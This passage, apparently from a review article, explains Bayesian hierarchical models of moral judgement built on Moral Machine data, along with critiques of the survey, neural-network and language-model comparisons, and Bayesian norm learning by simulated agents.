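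Kim and colleagues give infants and pregnant women as an example of two features that people probably value similarly. The covariance between the two weights helps estimate a respondent's weight on pregnant women even if they have never judged a dilemma involving one. Suppose both weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 in a group, with a correlation of 0.8. If Dina's weight on infants is 0.6 above the group norm, the best estimate of her weight on pregnant women is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 above the norm, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Without the covariance, the estimate would be the norm, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

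The model infers everything together using Bayes' rule:

P(w, w(g), Σ(g) | choices) ∝ P(choices | w)·P(w | w(g), Σ(g))·P(w(g))·P(Σ(g))

Kim and colleagues illustrated the model with 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen Danish respondents. They plotted the group norm, the covariance matrix and the weights of three people, which differed noticeably. But the model had to estimate 1,782 individual weights, 18 average weights and 171 variances and covariances, so there were more unknowns than answers. With so little data, the results depend heavily on the priors.

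The prior on the covariance matrix makes strong correlations improbable. With 18 features, it puts about 95% of its probability for any one correlation between −0.42 and 0.42. Estimating a correlation of 0.8 would therefore require a lot of data, and the covariance can contribute little in a small group.

The prior on the norm is more questionable. It is centred on 0, and its spread is given by Σ(g), the same matrix that describes how members differ from one another. This implies that where members agree, their norm is probably close to 0. Yet almost all members of a group can agree that humans matter far more than pets. Suppose four members' weights average 3, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. Given these exact weights and no other information about the spread, the most probable standard deviation under the model would be about 1.2, compared with 0.4 for 128 members. The prior can therefore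 exaggerate disagreement in small groups, which weakens partial pooling where it would be most accurate.

### The prediction test

For the main test, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents from the whole website and kept each person's first 13 answers. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from this group. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The researchers compared it with three simpler benchmark models.

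| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Each character and circumstance | One set shared by everyone |
| Benchmark 2 | Each abstract feature | One set shared by everyone |
| Benchmark 3 | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, with no group |
| Full model | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, drawn from a group |

Benchmark 2 uses complete pooling, benchmark 3 uses no pooling, and the full model uses partial pooling. As the samples grew, predictions improved for every model except benchmark 3. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 to abstraction. They attribute the full model's advantage over benchmark 2 to individual weights, and its advantage over benchmark 3 to group-level information.

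The last two margins are harder to interpret because the full model also has a covariance matrix, which all three benchmarks lack. Part of its advantage over benchmark 3 could come from modelling how certain weights vary together. To separate this effect from that of the group norm, the researchers would have needed a fourth benchmark with a group norm but no covariances.

The preprint shows the accuracies only as curves on a graph. The smallest samples are very noisy because four respondents provide only 20 answers to predict. If the true accuracy were 70%, a single sample of that size would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 128 respondents. The most informative comparison is therefore between the full model and benchmark 2 in the largest samples, since it shows what is gained by knowing about the individual as well as people in general.

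In the preprint, Kim and colleagues present the model as an account of how the human mind resolves a moral dilemma, but in the published abstract they present it as a way to build moral autonomous vehicles whose trade-offs reflect the ones people make. The prediction test suits the second aim better, because a model can predict people's answers without reproducing the thinking behind them.

The test also leaves out the theory's account of different groups. Although the respondents came from all over the world, the researchers treated each sample as a single group. They showed that knowing about other respondents helps predict a person's choices, but not that knowing about the person's compatriots helps more. A direct test would use the same respondents to compare this model with one that has a separate norm for each country.

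Knowing a respondent's country might improve predictions of individual choices only slightly, even when countries' averages clearly differ. Suppose the preference for the young is 0.4 in one country and 0.6 in another. Respondents would then save the younger group 70% of the time in the first country and 80% in the second, so the best guess in both would be that a respondent saves the younger group. The accuracy of the predicted probabilities would be a better measure of the benefit than how often the likelier answer is correct.

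The test also does not show that the weights apply outside the survey, because the last five dilemmas come from the same generator as the first eight. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether weights learned from one kind of dilemma predict choices in another. If Dina's weight on youth also predicted whom she would treat first in a hospital, that would be much better evidence that the model had measured one of her values and not just how she answers questions about cars.

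### Response times

The model also predicts that people will answer more slowly when two outcomes have nearly equal utilities, because the choice should be difficult. Kim and colleagues tested this on 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American respondents, and excluded answers that took more than two minutes. They measured the certainty of each decision as the distance between the predicted probability of swerving and 0.5. For Dina's dilemma, this distance is 0.25. On average, respondents answered more quickly when certainty was higher.

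This is evidence for the model because the researchers did not use response times to estimate the weights. Careless clicking is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce fast answers with low certainty. But people need longer to look at ten assorted characters than at a girl and an old man. If dilemmas with more characters also tend to be more evenly balanced, reading time alone could explain the pattern. The researchers did not compare dilemmas with equal numbers of characters, or check whether benchmark 2 predicts response times equally well.

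Kim and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent could use response times to learn people's values faster. A quick answer would indicate a large difference in utility between the two outcomes, while a long delay before a bad decision might indicate a mistake instead of bad values. These inferences could be wrong for someone who follows a simple rule. As Awad and colleagues point out, respondents could decide that the car should always go straight on. Someone who did so could answer every dilemma quickly, regardless of how much they valued the victims.

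Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, developed a model of both choices and response times. In a drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person then chooses the corresponding option. Here the weighted features of the dilemma determine how the evidence accumulates. In the simplest version of such a model, evidence for swerving grows at an average rate v, and each threshold is a distance a from the starting point. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

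P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The first formula is the logistic choice rule again, with 2av in place of the difference in utility. The second formula makes it possible to distinguish people who make the same choices for different reasons. One respondent might have v = 0.55 and a = 1, and another v = 0.275 and a = 2. Both swerve 75% of the time, but the second takes four times as long, because this person has a weaker preference and is more cautious. Kim and colleagues' original model would give them identical weights.

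The researchers trained the drift-diffusion model on 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents and report that it predicts both choices and response times. Kim's master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (2018), treats response time as an aid to learning from few observations, along with abstract features and the relationship between individuals and their society.

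### Who answered, and how seriously

The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample. Most of those who completed its demographic survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To test whether this skew affected the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the country's population in gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers.

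Reweighting cannot correct for traits that the survey did not measure, such as an interest in self-driving cars. Bigman and Gray, two critics of the survey, provide better evidence in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They gave simplified forced choices to samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain, and the results closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide averages. Self-selection therefore probably did not distort the average preferences much in these two countries. It could matter more elsewhere, especially because Awad and colleagues included countries with just over 100 respondents.

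A hierarchical model also has to estimate how much people differ, which none of these checks addresses. If people with unusual values are less likely to visit the website, the model will underestimate how much values vary in the population and pull its estimates of those people's values too strongly towards the norm.

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, asks whether visitors take the survey seriously, since it is presented as a game and people may get bored halfway through. Awad and colleagues found similar preferences at all 13 positions in a session, which suggests that boredom did not build up enough to change the averages. Some random answers would have little effect on the averages anyway. If one answer in ten were random, a 78% rate of sparing the young would appear as 75%. The risk is greater for individual estimates, because one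 random answer is an eighth of the data that Kim and colleagues' model uses for each person.

### What the dilemmas leave out

Respondents know exactly who everyone is and who will die, whereas a real car would have to estimate both. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty is unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Kim and colleagues could extend their formula by multiplying each victim's value by the probability of survival, but the survey cannot show whether people would treat risk this way. They might, for example, refuse any option that is certain to kill someone, even if the alternative had a higher expected number of deaths.

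The characters are also strangers to the respondent, so the data cannot be used to test principles central to the 2017 learning model, such as kinship and reciprocity. Awad and colleagues say that their earlier research on cars found no strong effect of such relationships. But participants in the 2015 trolley experiment distinguished between Hank's brother and a stranger, so a model trained on the Moral Machine would probably miss the effect of relationships in other dilemmas.

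The most serious dispute is over the survey's lack of an option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray argue that respondents therefore have no good way to say that a car should ignore gender, age or status. In their first study, 1,129 people had to choose which group a car should save, while another 1,223 could also choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% preferred it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

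Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection. In a second study, they reworded the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% of participants still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. 53.1% now preferred to save people who were obeying the law.

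The reply also contained new data from 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine, who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. They could choose equality by putting a slider in the middle. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness and two other factors with weak effects in the original survey, the most common position was equality. Social status was the only factor that showed a clear conflict. Respondents favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but equality on the slider.

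The slider responses make it more likely that the preference for the young is genuine, at least among these visitors. But each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier answers, which may have kept people close to those answers. The researchers also analysed only the sliders that people had moved, but this does not remove the influence of the starting point.

The dispute affects what the weights in Kim and colleagues' model mean, but not how accurately the model predicts forced choices. Suppose everyone puts the same weight on being female, and 87.7% save a woman over an otherwise identical man. The formula then requires a weight of ln(0.877/0.123), or 1.96. With a weight of 1.0 on being human, it predicts that people would save one woman over two men 72% of the time. Yet many of them may have used gender only to break a tie, and would save the two men without hesitation.

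The survey's mixed dilemmas partly protect against this error. They usually give respondents another reason to choose, such as the signal, and the preference for women in them is weak. Still, the model cannot distinguish people who want gender to count a little from people who want it to count for nothing but had to choose. It could do so if equal treatment were a third option with its own utility, but researchers would need answers from a survey that offers that option to estimate the utility.

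### Later hierarchical models

Sivill tested whether Kim and colleagues' approach also works on laboratory data from a German study in which 201 people completed a series of drives in virtual reality. On each drive, they had roughly 12 seconds to choose which lane to hit. The obstacles were male figures of different ages, and in some cases drivers could sacrifice themselves. Sivill adapted the formula to six features, including self-preservation, and the model predicted 82% of choices correctly.

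This replication is useful because the participants knew they were in a study and had to steer instead of clicking on a picture. It cannot show whether the model works better on one dataset than on the other, because accuracy depends on how many of the dilemmas are easy. Any sensible model would score well on a test in which one lane usually contains more people.

Sivill mainly criticises Kim and colleagues' use of a normal distribution, which they seem to have chosen for convenience. Under a normal distribution, only about one person in 3.5 million should be more than five standard deviations above the norm. In a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, about one person in 130 lies more than five units of spread above the centre. With such a prior, the model would pull its estimates for someone with very unusual answers less strongly towards the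 group, because such people would not be nearly impossible under the prior.

Sivill also found that predictions improved when the priors expressed deontological principles, which concern duties and not just outcomes. This supports the criticism that the original priors were not the best available. It also means that a designer's moral theory can influence the weights a model supposedly learns from the public, particularly when each person has given only a few answers.

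Other uses of the survey need less detail about individuals, or none. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million people to choose an action by a simulated vote. For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave language models 10,000 dilemmas, calculated nine preferences for each model, and measured their distance from the human averages. Individual people would also differ from those averages, and a hierarchical model could estimate by how much. That estimate would show whether a language model's preferences fall within the range of human disagreement.

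## Comparison with neural networks and language models

Kim and colleagues contrasted their model with deep learning, but they tested it only against simpler versions of itself. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, made the comparison with a neural network, using 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

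### Three thousand parameters against 22

Agrawal and colleagues began with three models that use the softmax choice rule. The utilitarian model has a weight for each of the 20 characters. The deontological model has two weights, one penalty for saving a group if the car has to swerve to do so and another for saving people who are crossing illegally. The hybrid model has all 22 weights. The neural network received the same information about each dilemma, but its more than 3,000 parameters let it combine that information in almost any way. The hybrid model, by contrast, assumes that the characters' values add up and that a girl is worth the same on either side of the road.

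These assumptions helped when data were scarce. The choice models did nearly as well with a small sample as with millions of decisions, while the network did badly with little data and improved steadily as the data grew. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that the network outperformed the choice models when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions.

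With the full data, the network predicted 76.8% of decisions correctly and the hybrid model 75.6%. The margin is small partly because people disagree. Even a lookup table that gives the majority's answer to every dilemma is right only 80.4% of the time, and that figure is inflated because the researchers tested the table on the same data they used to build it.

None of these models distinguishes between respondents, so the comparison tests the additive formula and not the partial pooling in Kim and colleagues' model.

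### Why the largest errors mislead

To improve a model, researchers usually look at the cases it gets most wrong. In a very large dataset, many of these cases are due to sampling error. Suppose 100 people judge each dilemma and the population is evenly split on all of them. By chance alone, the largest deviation from 50% will typically be about 9 percentage points among ten dilemmas and about 20 points among 10,000.

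Agrawal and colleagues express the problem as follows. Let y be a decision, f the true tendency behind it and g the simple model's prediction. Then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

where E is the average over all cases and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the network's prediction f̂ takes the place of y, the noise term disappears, but the network's own errors add two new terms:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

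When the new terms add up to less than σ², the network is a better guide to the simple model's mistakes than the data are. Because f is unknown, the researchers assumed that the sum was below σ² once the network outperformed the choice models. They call the method scientific regret minimization because it concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided.

The hybrid model's largest error against the raw data shows why this is useful. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could hit a dog and three cats instead. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, and in 44 similar dilemmas the figure was between 11.3% and 25.5%. The paper calls the result noise, but it is far too large to be sampling noise, which would be about 1.5 percentage points for 649 independent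 answers. More likely, someone answered the same dilemma hundreds of times or the website recorded the answers wrongly. The method evidently also protects against corrupted data, which the formula doesn't describe.

### What the simple model lacked

The disagreements between the two models were more informative. In one dilemma, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. Agrawal and colleagues report that 77.9% of respondents saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted only 41.1% because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the extra value it gave the woman over the cat.

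When the choice was between humans and animals, respondents seem to have focused on that contrast and cared less about other details. The researchers therefore added a weight that applies only when humans are on one side and animals on the other. They added similar weights for old against young and for the contrasts in the survey's other four dimensions. In three more rounds, they added finer contrasts and combinations, such as a car heading for old people who are crossing illegally.

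| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| After four rounds | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The first round closed a third of the gap in accuracy and the later rounds closed the rest. They also closed 0.016 of the 0.019 gap in AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen decision to save the left side above a randomly chosen decision to save the right.

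A more conventional search was much less successful. Agrawal and colleagues gave a Bayesian selection procedure 1,562 features, including combinations of two and three variables, and it reached only about 75.8%. Whether a dilemma sets humans against animals depends on all the characters in it, so no combination of three variables can express it. The simple model could match the network, but the researchers needed the network to find out which features to add.

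### Testing the new effects

Features found by searching through data may be due to chance, so Agrawal and colleagues preregistered three predictions and recruited 2,086 new participants online to test them.

The first was that people favour humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally and could hit a dog instead, 88% of people saved a homeless man but only 65% saved a criminal. The difference was significant in all 18 comparisons the researchers made.

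Another prediction concerned crossings without a signal, where nobody knows who is at fault. When the car was heading for a man and could hit a woman instead, only 14% of people saved him, well below 25%, the midpoint between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. When the car was heading for a woman, 55% saved her, close to the midpoint of 50%. People thus seem to give the benefit of the doubt to those they already prefer to save. All eight predictions about this pattern held.

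The evidence for the remaining effect is weaker. In the Moral Machine data, 64% chose to save a boy crossing illegally rather than an old man, but only 52% did so when each side also included an adult man. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the law, but not a group that includes an adult. In the new experiment, three of the four predicted differences were significant. But the paper's table gives 71% with the adult and 64% without, which is the opposite of what its text describes. Unless the column headings are swapped, these results contradict the explanation.

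Other researchers later used the method outside ethics. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), they replaced the network with Centaur, a general model of human behaviour built on a language model, and used it to improve a theory of how people choose between options with several attributes. The resulting model predicted as well as Centaur and remained interpretable. Centaur had outperformed many psychological models, but *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the comparison left out models based on cognitive architectures, detailed theories of how the parts of the mind work together.

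### Language models and average judgements

A network like the one built by Agrawal and colleagues can judge only dilemmas that its 42 input numbers can describe. Language models can judge almost any situation described in words, and they predict average opinion very well when cases are clear. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), the moral ratings that 16 language models gave to 68 items correlated with human ratings at 0.97 to 0.99.

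Language models do worse on dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* found that a tenfold increase in size reduces a model's distance from average human preferences by only about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. But size explained only half of the variation between models, and models that reason at length before answering were closer to human preferences, especially among the smaller ones.

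The averages also don't show how much people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the person posting was in the wrong. They asked each language model about a conflict as many times as there were human verdicts, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable. For the best single models, the average gap was 0.25. The gap was small when people agreed and rose to about 0.34 when they were almost evenly split, because the models tended to repeat the same answer, usually "acceptable".

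Part of this gap is due to chance. The dataset averages 32 verdicts per conflict, so even a perfect model would show a gap of about 0.10 when opinion was evenly split. The rest is a failure to represent disagreement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes the same pattern in decisions about who should receive a transplant: models seem to agree with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

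### How judgements shift with context

A model that predicts average answers may still respond wrongly when the details of a case change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 language models on 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule. They rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with someone close. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

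The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Relationships shifted people's judgements the most (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3), whereas benefits had the largest effect on most models. GPT-4o mini's judgements matched people's on 65% of the original dilemmas, the highest rate among the models the paper highlights. Those of OpenHermes, a much weaker model, matched on only 35%, but its shifts in response to benefits and suffering were more like people's.

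These comparisons between models are statistically weak. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to differ reliably from zero, and only three of the 18 correlations that the paper highlights do. The difference between what changes people's judgements and what changes the models' judgements matters more for the theory. The weight on kin in the 2017 learning model is meant to capture the effect of relationships, but nobody has tested whether that model would predict changes in people's judgements better than a language model does.

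Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, combined a language model with a structured model. Their system, COMETH, learns from 101 people who responded to short scenarios with blame, support or neither. The 300 scenarios cover six acts, such as stealing or euthanasia, with 50 for each.

For each act, COMETH groups scenarios that people judge similarly into "contexts". It measures how far a scenario's distribution of judgements p is from a context's distribution q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

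D = Σ p(r)·ln(p(r)/q(r))

The sum runs over the three responses r. If D is below 0.12 for some context, the scenario joins the closest context; otherwise it starts a new one. COMETH also merges contexts that become too similar. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night. Blame made up 18% of the responses, neutral 24% and support 59%. One context averages 8%, 33% and 59%, so D is about 0.06, which is low enough for the scenario to join that context.

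A language model then suggests descriptive features that distinguish the contexts, such as "armed attacker", and checks which scenarios have them. COMETH learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a context, and predicts that context's most common judgement.

Only about 17 people judged each scenario. With so few answers, roughly one scenario in eight would exceed the threshold by chance even if it belonged to an existing context, although merging can repair some of these errors. Morlat and colleagues chose the threshold using simulated samples of 1,000 answers, in which chance hardly matters. COMETH isn't Bayesian, because it sorts scenarios by a threshold and doesn't calculate a posterior. A hierarchical model would account for such small samples through partial pooling.

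The paper reports that COMETH matches the majority's judgement about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models alone. The second figure is doubtful because two of the three language models often failed to answer in the required format, and the detailed results are inconsistent. For one prompt about euthanasia, they show the Llama model agreeing with people every time and never giving a valid answer. Qwen, the largest of the three, always gave valid answers, so its results are the most reliable. The table shows Qwen's results averaged over prompts.

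| Act | Qwen alone | COMETH using Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH improved results for three acts and worsened them for the other three. It had learned from people's judgements of other scenarios about the same act, while Qwen had seen none, so a fairer test would have given Qwen those judgements as examples.

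### Is disagreement an error?

All these comparisons need a human standard, and people disagree. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used Bayesian inference to construct one. They studied a different task, detecting whether a text expresses moral concerns such as care, fairness or loyalty. Their data contain over 250,000 labels from almost 700 annotators. The model infers the true label of each text and each annotator's error rates together:

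P(z = k | labels) ∝ π(k)·Π θ(j, k, y(j))

Here z is the true label, π(k) is how common label k is, and θ(j, k, y(j)) is the probability that annotator j gives the label y(j) when the truth is k. Suppose 30% of texts express care, and each annotator reports care in 50% of the texts that express it and 10% of the texts that don't. If exactly one of three annotators reports care, the probability that the text expresses it is 0.0375/(0.0375 + 0.0567), or 0.40. If two do, it is 0.86. A majority vote would discard this uncertainty and label only the second text as expressing care.

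By this standard, the three language models tested typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. The models missed 19.4% of the moral content on average, while people missed 52.7%. The models also had a higher false alarm rate, 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people.

The method assumes that every text has one true label, so it treats disagreement as error. This is reasonable for deciding whether a text mentions fairness, but if researchers used the method to judge whether an act is wrong, it would count a minority's values as mistakes. Kim and colleagues' model instead treats consistent differences between people as differences in what they value. Choosing between these assumptions is partly a moral decision, so a better fit to the data can't settle it.

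Human judgements also change when people learn what others think. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to each judge two conflicts from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. Some participants then saw how many Reddit users disagreed with them, some saw how certain each side sounded, and some saw both. Afterwards, everyone judged the conflicts again.

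| Information shown | Changed their verdict or became less confident |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| Certainty of each side | 10.6% |
| Share who disagreed | 15.9% |
| Both | 12.1% |

Among participants who saw only the share of people who disagreed with them, 27.3% of judgements weakened when participants were in the minority and 7.9% when they were in the majority. When participants saw both kinds of information, the certainty of people who agreed with them still seemed to keep their judgements from weakening, but the certainty of people who disagreed no longer had a clear effect.

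Any system that shows people its predictions could influence the judgements it is trying to predict, because a forecast that most people will disapprove could make more of them disapprove. Social influence also makes Reddit a less reliable standard. Users can read earlier comments before they reply, so the split on the forum may differ from the one the same people would have produced independently.

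### Does the 2018 case still hold?

In 2018, the case for Bayesian models was that they needed little data and gave clear reasons for their predictions. For predicting average opinion, the data advantage has largely disappeared. A choice model still needs far fewer answers than a network trained from scratch, but a language model needs no new ones. Bayesian models may still have the advantage for individuals and for groups who have written little online. Researchers could test this for individuals by giving a language model the same eight answers per person that Kim and colleagues' model uses, but none of the studies here makes that comparison.

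Structured models are not generally more accurate than neural networks or language models. Agrawal and colleagues' final model matched their network's accuracy on the Moral Machine, where every dilemma consists of the same few elements. When situations are described in ordinary language, a person or a program first has to extract the features, and COMETH's uneven results suggest that this is now the harder part.

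A model is calibrated if people choose an option 70% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 70%. The network was almost perfectly calibrated, with a slope of 1.003 between predicted and actual shares, where 1 is ideal. Agrawal and colleagues don't report the slope for their final choice model, but that model equalled the network on a score that, in such a large sample, mostly reflects how much probability a model gave to people's actual answers. Language models are poorly calibrated on questions that divide people, and COMETH doesn't provide calibrated probabilities, as Morlat and colleagues acknowledge. Statistical structure still helps most clearly with this problem. Russo and colleagues estimated how often people mention different values for each topic, sampled values from that distribution, and told the language model to consider them. They report that this improved the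 model's alignment with people by 64.3%.

Structured models are still easier to interpret than neural networks, but this advantage shrinks as they become more accurate. Agrawal and colleagues' final model has about 210 weights. Its weight for a dog is 0.333, almost the same as for a man (0.339) and higher than for an old man (0.271). The preference for humans is in a separate weight of 1.034, which applies when humans are on one side and animals on the other. A regulator who read only the weights for individual characters would wrongly conclude that the public values dogs more than old men.

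Language models can explain their verdicts in plain words, but the explanations may not match people's reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people and models on 500 moral questions and found that models often gave different grounds even when they reached the majority's verdict. Studying the models' internal components has not yet provided a clear alternative to these explanations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) located components that 14 models relied on to prefer the morally better of two sentences. Removing those components reduced the preference by 30%, but reduced preferences between purely descriptive sentences by just as much.

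## Simulated agents that infer the norms of a group

A language model's training text covers most common moral rules, but a machine working in a particular household or hospital also has to learn local rules that may not be written down. Researchers who study groups of artificial agents call this norm identification. The norms here are rules, not averages of people's weights.

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, built an agent that learns rules from how others behave and whom they punish. It watches others travel through a network of 35 places. For every possible rule, such as a ban on visiting a certain place, it calculates the odds that the rule exists versus there being no rules at all. The researchers assumed that onlookers notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice, and that they punish an innocent step 1% of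 the time. If an onlooker punishes someone for visiting the place, the odds of a ban rise by a factor of 98, and if the visit goes unpunished, they fall by a factor of 50. After 20 observations of a society that mostly obeyed its rules, about 65% of the routes the agent chose were permissible.

Real onlookers let far more violations go unpunished, so a newcomer may have to learn mainly from what people do. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) left punishment out of their experiments and tested whether agents could learn rules just by watching.

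### Shared rules and private ends

The agents live in a simulated world where they gain a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and more slowly as the nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

The learner assumes that the other agents all pursue their own rewards while following one shared set of rules. An agent that walks past an apple has given up a reward, which suggests that a rule forbids taking it. Tan had earlier tested a similar assumption on people in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*.

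Oldenburg and Tan express this as a norm-augmented Markov game. An ordinary Markov game describes agents who act over time, where the current state and everyone's actions determine the probabilities of the next state and the agents' rewards. The new version adds each agent's beliefs about the rules, and a cost for breaking them:

R′ = R − Σ P(N)·Σ C(r)·v(r)

R is the ordinary reward. The outer sum runs over every possible set of rules N, and P(N) is the agent's current probability that N is the true set. The inner sum runs over the rules in N, where v(r) is 1 if the agent's behaviour breaks rule r and 0 otherwise, and C(r) is the cost of breaking it. The double sum works like the penalty δ·D(a) that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues subtract for a broken rule, except that it accounts for the agent's uncertainty about which rules exist.

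A prohibition consists of an action and the effect that makes it wrong, such as moving to a cell that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Agents normally gather apples while obeying the prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, they pursue its goal until they reach it.

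The researchers combined such conditions to generate 68 candidate rules: 31 prohibitions, 36 obligations to clean or to pay someone, and one obligation to punish violators. Some are absurd, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

### Updating one rule at a time

For each candidate rule r, the learner applies Bayes' rule to every action a that it sees. To find the likelihood P(a | r), it calculates how valuable each action would be to the other agent if r were the only rule, then applies the softmax choice rule with β = 1.

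Suppose an agent can step either onto an apple in someone else's territory or onto an empty cell. Ignoring later moves, stepping onto the apple is worth 0.99 and stepping onto the empty cell is worth −0.01, so an agent with no rules would avoid the apple with probability 0.27. If a rule forbids taking the apple and a violation subtracts 1 from a step's value, as in the experiments, both steps are worth −0.01 and the agent would avoid the apple with probability 0.50. Seeing the agent avoid the apple therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.50/0.27, or 1.86. Every candidate rule starts with a probability of 0.05. The probability of this rule rises to 0.09 after one such observation, 0.54 after five and 0.96 after ten.

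The learner then has to decide which rules to obey. The 68 possible rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, too many to weigh one by one, so Oldenburg and Tan use two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys any rule whose probability is at least 0.95. With sampling, it draws a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again. An agent that gives a rule a probability of 0.4 ignores it under thresholding but obeys it about 40% of the time under sampling. Sampling is riskier, but it lets agents try out rules that no agent is sure of.

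### What the learner got right and wrong

In the main experiment, a learner that used thresholding watched three experienced agents who followed five of the 68 rules. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods need millions. The comparison favours the Bayesian learner because it started with a list of candidate rules that included the right ones, and with good models of the world and of what the other agents wanted.

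Recall is the share of active rules that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of accepted rules that were active. The last two columns are estimates calculated from these averages.

| Steps | Recall | Precision | Active rules accepted | False rules accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

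A precision of 0.32 is much better than the 0.07 random guessing would achieve. But as the learner observed more, it kept accepting false rules even after it had found most of the real ones. When the experienced agents followed only one rule, the learner still ended up with about nine false rules.

Many of the false rules may be harmless. If nobody may take apples from someone else's territory, then nobody may take them from a sparse patch of it, and the list contains eight such narrower bans. A cleaner who must clean the river when it is 30% dirty must also clean it at 35%, 40% and so on, which gives six more candidate rules. An agent that follows the two broader rules already obeys these 14, but accepting them still counts as an error. Cranefield and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring whether the agent's behaviour was permissible rather than whether it had identified the exact rules.

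The learner accepts overlapping rules because it evaluates each one as if no others existed. Suppose two rules predict exactly the same behaviour and each has a prior probability of 0.05. Even after seeing that behaviour many times, the learner should be sure only that at least one of the rules exists, which gives each a probability of 0.51. Instead, it counts all the evidence in favour of both rules and becomes almost certain of each.

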